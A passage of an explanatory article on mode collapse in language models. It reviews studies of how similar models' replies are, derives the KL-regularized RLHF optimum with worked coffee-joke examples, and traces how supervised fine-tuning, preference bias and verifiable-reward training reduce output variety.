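The researchers also doubled the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, set to drop any token less than a tenth as probable as the top token. Even then, 81% of pairs had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8. In another test, they wrote four paraphrases of each of 30 queries and gave them to 42 models. Similarity averaged 0.82 between replies to the same wording and 0.78 between replies to different wordings, so the repetition did not depend much on the exact wording of the prompt.

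Different models' replies also resembled each other, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. GPT-4o's replies had a similarity of 0.88 to one another and 0.81 to those of DeepSeek-V3, which comes from a different company in a different country. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a page about success and wealth, though this is less surprising because they share a developer.

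The researchers also pooled the 1,250 replies that the 25 models gave to each query and selected the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct answers, all 50 would come from one model.

The paper's best-known example is the request for a metaphor about time. The researchers reduced the embeddings of the 1,250 replies to two dimensions, plotted them, and saw two main clusters, a larger one centred on "time is a river" and a smaller one on "time is a weaver".

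### How similar is 0.8?

Replies to different queries are a poor baseline for similarity, because a description of iPhone cases and a metaphor about time would have little in common even if a model gave the same two answers every time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared replies to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used replies that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. To separate the ideas, they had Claude Fable 5 sort the replies by their text and, as a second method, used an algorithm to group them by their embeddings. The median similarity between replies with different ideas was 0.70 by one method and 0.72 by the other.

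| Pairs of replies to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two replies from a model, with min-p (Jiang and colleagues) | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by Claude Fable 5 (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 54% | 20% |
| Different groups of embeddings (Schaeffer and colleagues) | 61% | 32% |

Pairs with a similarity above 0.8 are still two to three times as common among the models' replies as among replies with different ideas. The models do repeat themselves, but less than a comparison with unrelated text would suggest. Vendi scores can understate variety for the same reason. Four replies with four different ideas and a similarity of 0.7 between every pair would score only 2.2 out of a possible 4.

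The finding that the 50 most similar replies came from eight models also lacked a second point of comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that 50 replies drawn at random would include about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to 1, the count if every reply came from the same model, than to 22. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 independent human writers.

They also rejected the description of the time metaphors as two clusters. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the variation in the embeddings, and three clustering methods gave anywhere from 4 to 52 clusters per topic in their own data, which is a reason to distrust cluster counts in general. Reading the text was more informative. In the replies from the 43 original models, 90% compared time to a river, 3% compared it to weaving, and the rest used many rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the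 twelve topics they tried with newer models, so results for time overstate the general problem.

Correcting two clusters to one huge cluster hardly makes the models look more creative. The correction matters more for remedies, because a model that already sometimes produces the rarer metaphors could be made to produce them more often.

Neither study had human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might favour that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies through crowdsourcing but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they left the results out. Without a reliable set of human answers, the target distribution in the definition of mode collapse is unknown for these prompts.

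### Models from 2026

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the measurement on 15 models, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the newest. They asked each model for metaphors about twelve topics and collected 50 replies per topic. The average similarity between replies from the same model was 0.805, about the level that Jiang and colleagues had reported for older models. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different and the 15 models included older ones such as GPT-4o, but it shows no sign of improvement.

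In this newer set, 80.5% of the 750 time-metaphor replies included a river. Some replies offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that settled on one, 85% used the river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, about the same as for the five coffee jokes when joke A's share was 0.85.

A second study suggests that a model's first answer shows only some of what it can produce. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, for ranked lists of answers to the 100 Infinity-Chat queries. They measured how much the lists overlapped, giving more weight to items near the top, and compared the result with randomly shuffled answers. The overlap was greater than chance on 93 of the 100 queries. It averaged 6.5 times the chance level for the 24 narrowest queries, such as requests to paraphrase a sentence, but only 1.09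 times for the 13 broadest. Part of this difference is automatic, because their measure of a query's breadth includes overlap.

Requests for time metaphors produced some of the broadest ranges of ideas in this study, although they had produced some of the least varied answers when models gave one metaphor at a time. Both findings can be true if models nearly always start with the river and reach other ideas further down a list. The models' ideas overlapped more than chance would predict, but the models were not interchangeable. When they answered in assigned personas, a simple classifier using only the ideas identified which of the nine models had produced them 88% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

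### Where automatic scores and people differ

Researchers have rarely tested measures of variety against human judgement. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Guy Tevet and Jonathan Berant in which embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content but still did worse than human raters. All the neural measures did even worse on texts chosen so that differences in wording did not indicate differences in content, which suggests that their success came partly from detecting differences in wording.

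The NoveltyBench classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of the pairs in its own test. Liu and colleagues found 88% agreement on 100 pairs of answers to Infinity-Chat queries. People often disagree about creative writing, so they would not reach 100% either. Language models can also act as judges, but they tend to prefer text that resembles their own, and their ratings change with the wording of the instructions. The metaphor counts above share these weaknesses, since Claude Fable 5 did the labelling.

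Measures of variety can also rise without a clear gain in ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The number of independent directions in which each model's embeddings varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9, by a calculation much like the Vendi score. The effective number of ideas across all the models rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. However, the labeller failed to classify many more of the poetic replies than of the others, so some new ideas may have gone uncounted.

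Automatic scores of quality have similar problems. Jiang and colleagues asked people to rate replies to 50 of their queries from 1 to 5 and to choose between pairs of replies. Each reply or pair was judged by 25 people, which gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 choices. The raters often disagreed about which reply was better. The researchers then scored the same replies with six reward models and four language-model judges, and used 56 language models to measure how probable each reply was. The correlation with the average human rating, where 1 would be perfect agreement, was 0.36 for the language models' probabilities, 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges.

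These correlations are weak, and the paper reports that they are even weaker for replies that divided the raters. For the 60 replies with the highest entropy in their ratings, the correlation was 0.18 for the reward models and 0.28 for the judges. The size of the drop depends on the measure of disagreement. For the 60 replies with the most raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation was 0.32, almost as high as for the full set.

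The paper also reports that the reward models' scores correlate less with human ratings among replies that people rated about equally, though the size of the drop again depends on the method. The correlation fell to 0.10 when the researchers picked the 40% of replies with the closest ratings in the whole collection, but was still 0.30 when they picked them separately for each query. Some drop is unavoidable, since small differences between average ratings are partly noise that no scorer could predict.

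Jiang and colleagues are concerned about using such scores to guide training. A reward model may score one reply higher than another even when people like both equally well on average. If that happens with coffee jokes A and B, reinforcement learning will move probability from B to A, even though the people whose preferences it is meant to follow don't prefer A on average.

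## Why reward-based training concentrates probability

How much probability moves from joke B to joke A depends on the gap between their scores and on β, the weight of the KL penalty. A short derivation gives the exact amount, which can be large even when the gap is very small.

### The distribution that training aims for

RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Papers on the subject usually write π for the output distribution of the model in training and π_ref for that of the reference model. If R(y) is the reward for reply y, the quantity to maximize is

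J = Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Since R(y) is the same as β · log(exp(R(y)/β)), the two sums fit into one:

J = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)] )

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β if the terms in square brackets added up to 1, which they usually don't. Let Z be their total. Dividing each term by Z gives a proper distribution,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

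and J becomes

J = β · log(Z) − β · D(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative. J is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π*. This optimum is each reply's reference probability multiplied by exp(R(y)/β), then rescaled so that the results add up to 1.

If joke A scores 1, the other four score 0 and β is 1, then Z is 0.40 × 2.718 + 0.60, or 1.69, and joke A's optimal probability is 1.09/1.69, or 0.64. At this optimum, J is 0.52, compared with 0.40 for the reference distribution and 0.08 for always producing joke A. Lowering β to 0.1 raises joke A's optimal probability to 0.99993.

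The formula also applies to DPO, because Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from it. In principle, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum if they start from the same reference model and recover the same preferences.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used the formula, which researchers had known for years, to work out whether a perfectly trained model would give varied replies. They concluded that under common settings it often wouldn't, even with unlimited computing power and good data.

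### Small gaps in reward

Their main tool is the ratio between the optimal probabilities of two replies. Z cancels out, which leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp( (R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β )

If two replies start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the other. At β = 0.02, the ratio is exp(5), or about 148. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, the ratio is more than 10^43. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means only that a person has a 52.5% chance of preferring the higher-scoring reply.

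The table shows the optimum for the coffee jokes when joke E, the rarest, scores 0.1 more than the other four.

| Joke | Reference | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| E | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

Some columns don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. At β = 0.1, the model's jokes are slightly more varied than the reference model's, because joke E was initially rare. At β = 0.02, the model tells joke E almost every time. Each joke in the table is a single string. A real reward model also scores different wordings of the same joke differently, so a small β favours one wording as well as one joke.

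Jokes A and E are equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. The gap is 0.1 and the ratio is 5, so this happens at β = 0.1/log(5) = 0.062. Halving β from there makes joke E five times as likely as joke A. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this prediction in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but was almost seven times rarer in the reference distribution. They calculated that the more likely output of the two would switch at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

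The same arithmetic affects people with minority tastes. Suppose 60% of people prefer joke A to joke B, odds of 1.5 to 1, and the reference model gives the two jokes equal probability. The optimal ratio of A to B is then 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. With β at 1, the model tells joke A 60% of the time and joke B 40% of the time, matching people's preferences. With β at 0.1, the ratio is 58 to 1, and joke B's share falls below 2%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 has the same effect. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues described this problem in 2024 and called it preference collapse. They argued that RLHF with a KL penalty can leave a minority preference almost entirely unrepresented, and that a more accurate reward model would not fix this because the objective itself causes the problem.

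### Equal rewards

When two replies have the same reward, the exponential term equals 1, so the optimal ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model for any β. If jokes A and D are the only ones that comply with a format instruction, both get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. As β shrinks, the total probability of jokes A and D approaches 1, but their ratio stays at 0.40 to 0.12, so joke A ends up at 0.77 and joke D at 0.23. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one of two equally good outputs was 15 times as likely as the other both in the reference distribution and after training.

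They count this as a failure of variety because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward reply is highly probable. By that standard, a correct proof that the reference model almost never writes should become common, and it doesn't. But if the target is the reference model's distribution over acceptable replies, nothing has collapsed. The two standards suit different purposes. A chemist looking for new molecules wants the rare good candidates to become common, while a company building a chatbot might be satisfied if training removed only the bad replies.

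Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, studies right-or-wrong rewards and calls the limiting distribution the filtered model. Sampling from it is equivalent to sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong answer. Among distributions that produce only correct answers, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. With perfect training, a very small β therefore does not reduce the variety of correct answers.

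A very small β is also unnecessary in theory. For rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal share of correct answers depends only on β and on the share that the reference model gets right. Dymetman calculates that reaching 90% correct requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%. A β that is mild for one model can therefore be extreme for another. By the same formula, going from 10% to 99% requires a β of about 0.15, which is 150 times the common value of 0.001.

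The argument for collapse at the optimum is therefore much stronger for learned reward models than for programs that check answers. A learned reward model gives nearly every reply a different score, so a smaller β concentrates probability on the top-scoring replies. When a program only marks answers right or wrong, a smaller β shifts probability from wrong replies to right ones without changing the ratios between the right ones' probabilities.

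### Scoring one reply at a time

The average reward is a weighted average of the scores of individual replies, so no mixture of replies can score higher than the single best one. Only the KL penalty can favor a mixture, and it does so only by keeping the model close to the reference model. If the reference model already tells joke A too often, neither the reward nor the penalty corrects this.

Christiano pointed out a related limitation in his exchange with janus. The reward model scores a prompt and one reply, so its score can't depend on the model's other replies to the same prompt. People care about those other replies because many copies of the model answer many users. For example, a rater who reads one joke can't mark it down for being the same joke everyone else got. Christiano thought that a model trained this way could still learn to randomize sensibly in the limit, but that it might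 need orders of magnitude more labels.

For example, raters who compare "heads" with "tails" as the result of a coin flip should split evenly, but a 55 to 45 split in 100 comparisons could easily happen by chance. A reward model that fits this split scores heads higher by log(55/45), or 0.20. At β = 0.02, the optimal model would then answer "heads" more than 20,000 times as often as "tails". To keep the typical ratio below 1.5, the error in the reward gap would have to be about 0.008, which takes roughly 60,000 comparisons for this prompt alone. This figure is only a rough guide, because a real reward model also learns from similar prompts. At β = 1, however, 100 comparisons would be enough, since a gap of 0.20 would produce a ratio of only 1.22.

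### Some probability is not variety

One published result seems to contradict this. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train two models against each other. One inserts errors into mathematical reasoning, and the other tries to detect them. A KL penalty discourages both from moving away from their starting points. Juneja and colleagues prove that this penalty leaves every possible action with a non-zero probability, which they describe as avoiding mode collapse.

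The proof is consistent with the formula for π*. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every reply the reference model could produce keeps some probability at the optimum. With a score of 1 for joke A, 0 for the others and β at 0.1, joke E still has a probability of about 0.000009. A user would have to ask about 110,000 times, on average, to get it once.

GX-Chen and colleagues are concerned with how probability is spread, which the proof does not cover. In this example, the effective number of jokes is 1.00 to two decimal places, although all five remain possible. The example is also a severe case of mode collapse under Lin and colleagues' definition, since jokes B to E make up 0.60 of the reference distribution and only 0.00007 of the model's output. A guarantee that every reply remains possible has little practical value unless it also keeps each reply likely enough for users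 to notice it.

### The direction of the KL divergence

Many researchers instead attribute mode collapse to the asymmetry of the KL divergence. RLHF penalizes the reverse KL divergence, D(π ‖ π_ref). Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL divergence, D(π_ref ‖ π). Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, which suggests that the standard penalty causes the collapse and that the forward version would prevent it.

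The textbook contrast between reverse and forward KL comes from fitting a single bell curve to data with two separate peaks. Minimizing reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, because reverse KL heavily penalizes probability in the empty space between them. Minimizing forward KL stretches the curve over both, because forward KL heavily penalizes missing a peak. No bell curve can match the data, so the two measures lead to different compromises. GX-Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with a flexible model that had a separate adjustable probability for each output. Minimizing either measure then led to the same two-peaked distribution, because each is zero only when the match is exact.

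For a flexible model, what matters is the shape of the optimum. Replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one changes the optimum to

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant, greater than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Small reward gaps no longer have an exponential effect, but probability can still concentrate heavily. If joke E scores 0.1 more than the other jokes and β is 0.02, its optimal probability is 0.82 under the forward penalty, compared with 0.93 under the reverse one. Replies with equal rewards keep their reference ratio under both penalties. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a forward penalty is not, in general, the same as minimizing the forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the mass-covering intuition does not carry over.

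Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) defend the older explanation for verifiable-reward training, blaming the mode-seeking reverse KL divergence and arguing that researchers have neglected the alternatives. Dymetman agrees in part. GX-Chen and colleagues assume that the model can represent the optimum, but a language model generates text one token at a time, and for some simple correctness checks no such model can reproduce the filtered distribution exactly. In those cases the direction of the divergence matters again, as it did for the bell curve.

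Dymetman's toy example uses sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The model being trained chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it can't reliably repeat the first. Before training, about 35% of the reference model's output was correct. Training with β at 0.2 put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, while lowering β to 0.1 put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered distribution, by contrast, has an effective number of about seven sequences.

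Training the same limited model to minimize the forward KL divergence from the filtered distribution kept its output far more varied, but only 39% of that output was correct.

The model's limits don't fully explain the collapse onto 000 either. A model that copies each symbol from the one before can produce 000, 111 and 222, all of which are correct. If it keeps these three in their reference proportions, it also has a smaller KL penalty than a model that produces only 000. The limited model could therefore have scored higher with more variety, but training failed to find that solution. Dymetman reports a similar failure in a model with no such limit. That model still collapsed at small β, but much less so when training began from a solution found at a moderate β.

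### What the training process adds

Dropping the KL penalty, as the Olmo 3 team did for verifiable-reward training, also removes the unique optimum. Any distribution that produces only correct answers earns the maximum reward of 1, whether it contains one answer or thousands. Which of these distributions the model ends up with depends entirely on how training proceeds.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this process in a stripped-down setting. The model has one adjustable number for each possible outcome, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. Training follows the gradient of the average reward in very small steps, with no sampling error. Let p be an outcome's current probability and a its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. At each moment,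 the number for outcome i rises at a rate of p_i · a_i. For two outcomes i and j,

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

If two outcomes are both correct, they have the same advantage, but the more common one has a larger probability p, so it grows faster. Its lead then makes it grow faster still. Sinha and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer loop and conclude that collapse is inevitable.

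In this example, a model must answer either 1 or 2 in a required format. At first, it produces 1 with probability 0.50, 2 with probability 0.30 and an invalid output with probability 0.20. Either valid answer earns a reward of 1, and an invalid output earns 0. Solving the equations for this case gives the following results.

| Share of valid answers | Probability of 1 | Probability of 2 | Ratio |
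|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (start) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 99% | 0.78 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.5 |

With a KL penalty, the optimal ratio would stay at 1.7. Without one, the ratio grows as long as invalid answers remain, even though both valid answers earn the same reward. The growth slows because the advantage of a valid answer equals the share of invalid ones, which shrinks towards zero. Complete collapse is the limit of this process, and a developer who stopped at 99% would still see many 2s.

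Sinha and colleagues overstate their result in places. They write in the abstract that the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference in reward, but in the theorem the change depends on each outcome's probability multiplied by its advantage. Their claim that collapse is inevitable also applies only when the objective is average reward alone. They accept that a KL penalty opposes the pressure towards collapse, but add that developers have to tune it carefully.

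GX-Chen and colleagues ran almost the same test on a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. They prompted it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. They trained it with a KL penalty, varying β and the random seed between runs. All but one of the runs with the ordinary reward collapsed onto a single answer, usually 1, which had been the more likely answer before training.

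The experiment supports the paper's title, but the paper's formula does not fully explain the results. At the optimum, the two answers keep the ratio they had before training. If the model originally favoured 1 overwhelmingly, a run that ended with only 1s could be close to the optimum. But if only most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, some must have settled on 2, and no value of β makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers become the more likely one. Chance differences in early sampling, amplified by the feedback loop, better explain those runs.

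Sinha and colleagues found the same kind of failure on a grid with four equally rewarded peaks. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for verifiable-reward training that compares each sampled answer with the average of its group. GRPO put most of the probability on one peak, even with a bonus for entropy.

Researchers who train reasoning models often see the loop as a fall in entropy during training. A 2025 analysis by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, as summarized by GX-Chen and colleagues, found that entropy falls when the more probable actions also tend to have higher advantages. In the coffee joke example, raising the probability of joke A from 0.40 to 0.60 and shrinking the others in proportion lowers entropy from 1.45 to 1.19. Raising joke E from 0.08 to 0.20 instead increases entropy to 1.52. A model that is already good at a task usually gives its best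 answers most often, so rewarding correct answers tends to reduce entropy, though part of that reduction is only the loss of wrong answers.

Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, is a better sign of damage. Li and colleagues and Dymetman both describe a pattern in which verifiable-reward training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large k, sometimes below the base model's level. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 5%. Its pass@1 is 27.5%, and its pass@100 is over 99% because it will almost certainly solve both problems at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises the first rate to 100% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 50% but pass@100 falls to 50%.

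The optimum, π*, can't produce this pattern on the training problems, because for each prompt it gives correct answers at least as much total probability as the reference model did. Pass@k therefore can't fall for any k. A fall must come from the training process, from limits on what the model can represent, or from a failure to generalize to new problems. This is evidence against the strongest version of GX-Chen and colleagues' argument, in which the loss of variety is simply the result of solving the objective correctly.

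Real training can also stop far short of the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model on WildChat prompts with a learned reward model, then tested it on NoveltyBench. The average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 before training to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with a similar algorithm. Both changes are well within the margin of error of about 0.25. The average distance between embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.193. These losses are small compared with what the formula allows at low β. The starting model had already been post-trained, so it may have lost much of its variety before this experiment.

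## How training data and human preferences narrow the outputs

At the optimum of RLHF, two jokes with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model, however small β is. But equally good jokes may get different rewards, because the rewards come from people's choices and people tend to prefer text that feels familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this tendency typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse.

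### Typicality bias

The hypothesis that raters favor typical text comes from psychology. People like things more after repeated exposure, and they tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. They also think less critically about information that fits what they already believe. A rater comparing two coffee jokes of equal merit would therefore lean towards the one that sounds more like other jokes.

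Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a reply y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real merit of the reply, and π_ref is its probability under a base model. Since a base model learns to predict a huge amount of text, this probability is a rough measure of how typical the reply is. The number α is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, raters respond only to merit. (The full equation also has a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels out.)

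To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies, matching replies that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They computed each reply's log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and checked whether the more probable reply had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a margin of 0.07.

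An α of 0.57 is a moderate bias. If the tokens of one reply are on average 2.7 times as probable as those of the other, a large gap, a rater has a 64% chance of preferring the more probable reply. If they are only 1.2 times as probable, the chance is about 53%.

Some of this preference may reflect real quality. Helpfulness covers more than correctness, and a clear, well-organized reply may be both more probable and better. Correctness ratings are also coarse, so two replies with the same score can still differ in correctness. In either case, α would include some quality that the correctness ratings missed.

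In a second test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 2,500 pairs from each of several other preference datasets. People preferred the reply that a base model rated more probable in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so this test can't distinguish a preference for familiar text from a preference for correct answers. The effect was generally stronger with larger base models, possibly because they measure typicality better or because their probabilities reflect quality better.

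In Jiang and colleagues' study, ratings of open-ended replies were also weakly positively correlated with the replies' probability under language models. Together, these results make it likely that raters favour typical text, but they don't establish how much of the preference is bias.

### From a small bias to a narrow distribution

Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum of RLHF gives

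π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp( r_true(y)/β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The extra exponent appears because exp(α · log π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β). The second factor is the same for all replies of equal merit, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref(y)^γ. When there is no typicality bias, γ is 1 and these replies keep the same probability ratios as in the reference model. Typicality bias raises γ above 1, which shifts probability toward replies that were already common.

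Suppose the five coffee jokes are equally good and γ is 4. Raising 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08 to the fourth power and rescaling gives joke A a probability of 0.85, joke B 0.13 and joke C 0.02, while jokes D and E fall below 0.01. Joke A goes from 3.3 times as likely as joke D to 123 times as likely. Sampling from the original distribution at a temperature of 0.25 would have the same effect.

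Typicality bias always favours jokes that were already common, whereas other small differences in reward could favour any joke, including the rare joke E. This bias could therefore help explain why models from different companies give similar answers, since their base models learned from much of the same web text. Collecting more comparisons from the same kind of raters wouldn't remove it, because even a reward model that predicted those raters perfectly would reproduce their preference for familiar answers.

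The value γ = 4 is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-probabilities per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies that are all n tokens long, the conversion gives γ = 1 + α/(nβ). With α at 0.57, the exponent depends heavily on length and on β:

| Length of the replies | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens (a short joke) | 1.3 | 2.4 | 29.5 |
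| 200 tokens (a short scene) | 1.03 | 1.1 | 3.9 |

The bias has little effect on long replies when the KL penalty is strong, but a large effect at the commonly used value of 0.001. These exponents describe the optimum, and training may stop well before reaching it.

In janus's test on text-davinci-002, raising the temperature did not restore sensible variety. A higher temperature would undo pure sharpening, so this result suggests that training changed more than the sharpness of the distribution.

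### Three routes from one base model

Typicality bias can enter training directly only where people, or models trained on people's choices, compare replies. If it caused most of the lost variety, the largest drop should come at the preference stage. The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI provide a way to check this. Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 checkpoints of 7 billion parameters each, which include the base model and the models along three training routes from it.

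The Think route trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, with SFT examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct route trains the model to answer directly, with SFT examples from a broader set of sources, including several GPT models. Both routes continue with DPO and then verifiable-reward training. The six RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO.

The researchers collected 16 replies to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the written reasoning and calculated the average embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 sets.

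| Route | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

(The Think stages add up to the total. Rounding accounts for any gaps of a point.)

On the Think route, nearly all the loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where nobody compares replies, so typicality bias at the preference stage can't have caused it. The bias might have acted earlier and indirectly through the teacher models, which had been through their own post-training.

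The losses are too large to come from the sampling settings. The study sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The base model's developers recommend 1.0, but using 0.6 lowered that model's average distance by only 11%. By the Vendi score, 16 replies from the base model contained about 3.4 different answers on average, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. For stories, the number fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

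Quality rose as variety fell. GPT-4.1-mini preferred stories from the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's stories in about 97% of comparisons, but it preferred the RL-Zero models' stories in only about half. The RL-Zero models also solved between 50% and 61% of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Much of RL-Zero's variety may therefore have survived because the training changed the models so little.

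One RL-Zero model, which trained for longer on code, is an exception. It solved 66.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, at the first attempt, up from 1.6% for the base model. The average distance between its programs rose slightly, from 0.411 to 0.439. Reinforcement learning can evidently improve a model a great deal without reducing the overall variety of its output, at least on one task. Among correct programs alone, however, the average distance fell from 0.123 for the base model to 0.071.

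### How example replies narrow a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can narrow a model by working as intended. If a teacher model tells joke A 85% of the time, a student that imitates it perfectly will too. The student inherits the teacher's mode collapse even though its training used no rewards or preference comparisons.

This fits the difference between the two routes. Think learned from two teachers and had lost 62% of the base model's variety after SFT, while Instruct learned from more sources and had lost 38%. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model that had just finished SFT and, on a typical task, recovered about 40% of the variety that model had lost, so a fine-tuning stage can restore variety as well as remove it.

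Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who care about variety to use several teacher models with different training rather than rely on one or two. The study doesn't test this advice directly, because Think and Instruct differ in their starting points, the tasks in their examples and the presence of written-out reasoning, as well as in the number of teachers. The researchers say only that the losses vary with the data, and they call for experiments that change the data alone.

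Adding teacher models would also help less if they all tended to give the same answers. If one teacher nearly always outputs joke A and another nearly always outputs joke B, a student trained equally on both will output each joke a little under half the time. If both teachers nearly always output joke A, the second adds almost no variety. Jiang and colleagues found that models from different companies often give similar replies, so a group of teachers may provide less variety than its size suggests.

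Instruct did not end up with more variety despite its broader SFT data. DPO removed another 23 points, and the two routes finished at 34% and 38%. More varied SFT examples may only delay the loss of variety if later training stages stay the same.

### Suppressing the reasoning

Writing out the reasoning first might itself push a Think model's answers towards one conclusion. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues started each reply with an empty block of reasoning, so the model had to answer immediately. If writing out the reasoning caused the narrowing, the answers should have become more varied.

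On most tasks, turning off reasoning did little to make the finished Think model's answers more varied. The average distance between answers rose from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. For stories it rose from 0.199 to 0.245, still far below the base model's 0.540. Without reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval.

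The paper reports no recovery of variety on any task, but its own figures for summaries contradict this:

| Set of texts to summarize | Base model | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (forum posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| XSum (news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Without reasoning, the distance on the forum posts returned almost to the base model's level, but the summaries became worse. The judge preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries in 38% of comparisons with reasoning and 12.5% without it. The extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries, which would not help a user. Still, the conclusion that the narrowing lies in the model's weights rather than in the reasoning format is well supported only for the other tasks.

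*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) supports the same conclusion for fiction. The study collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages and found that turning on a model's reasoning mode did not change how often it reused the same character names.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

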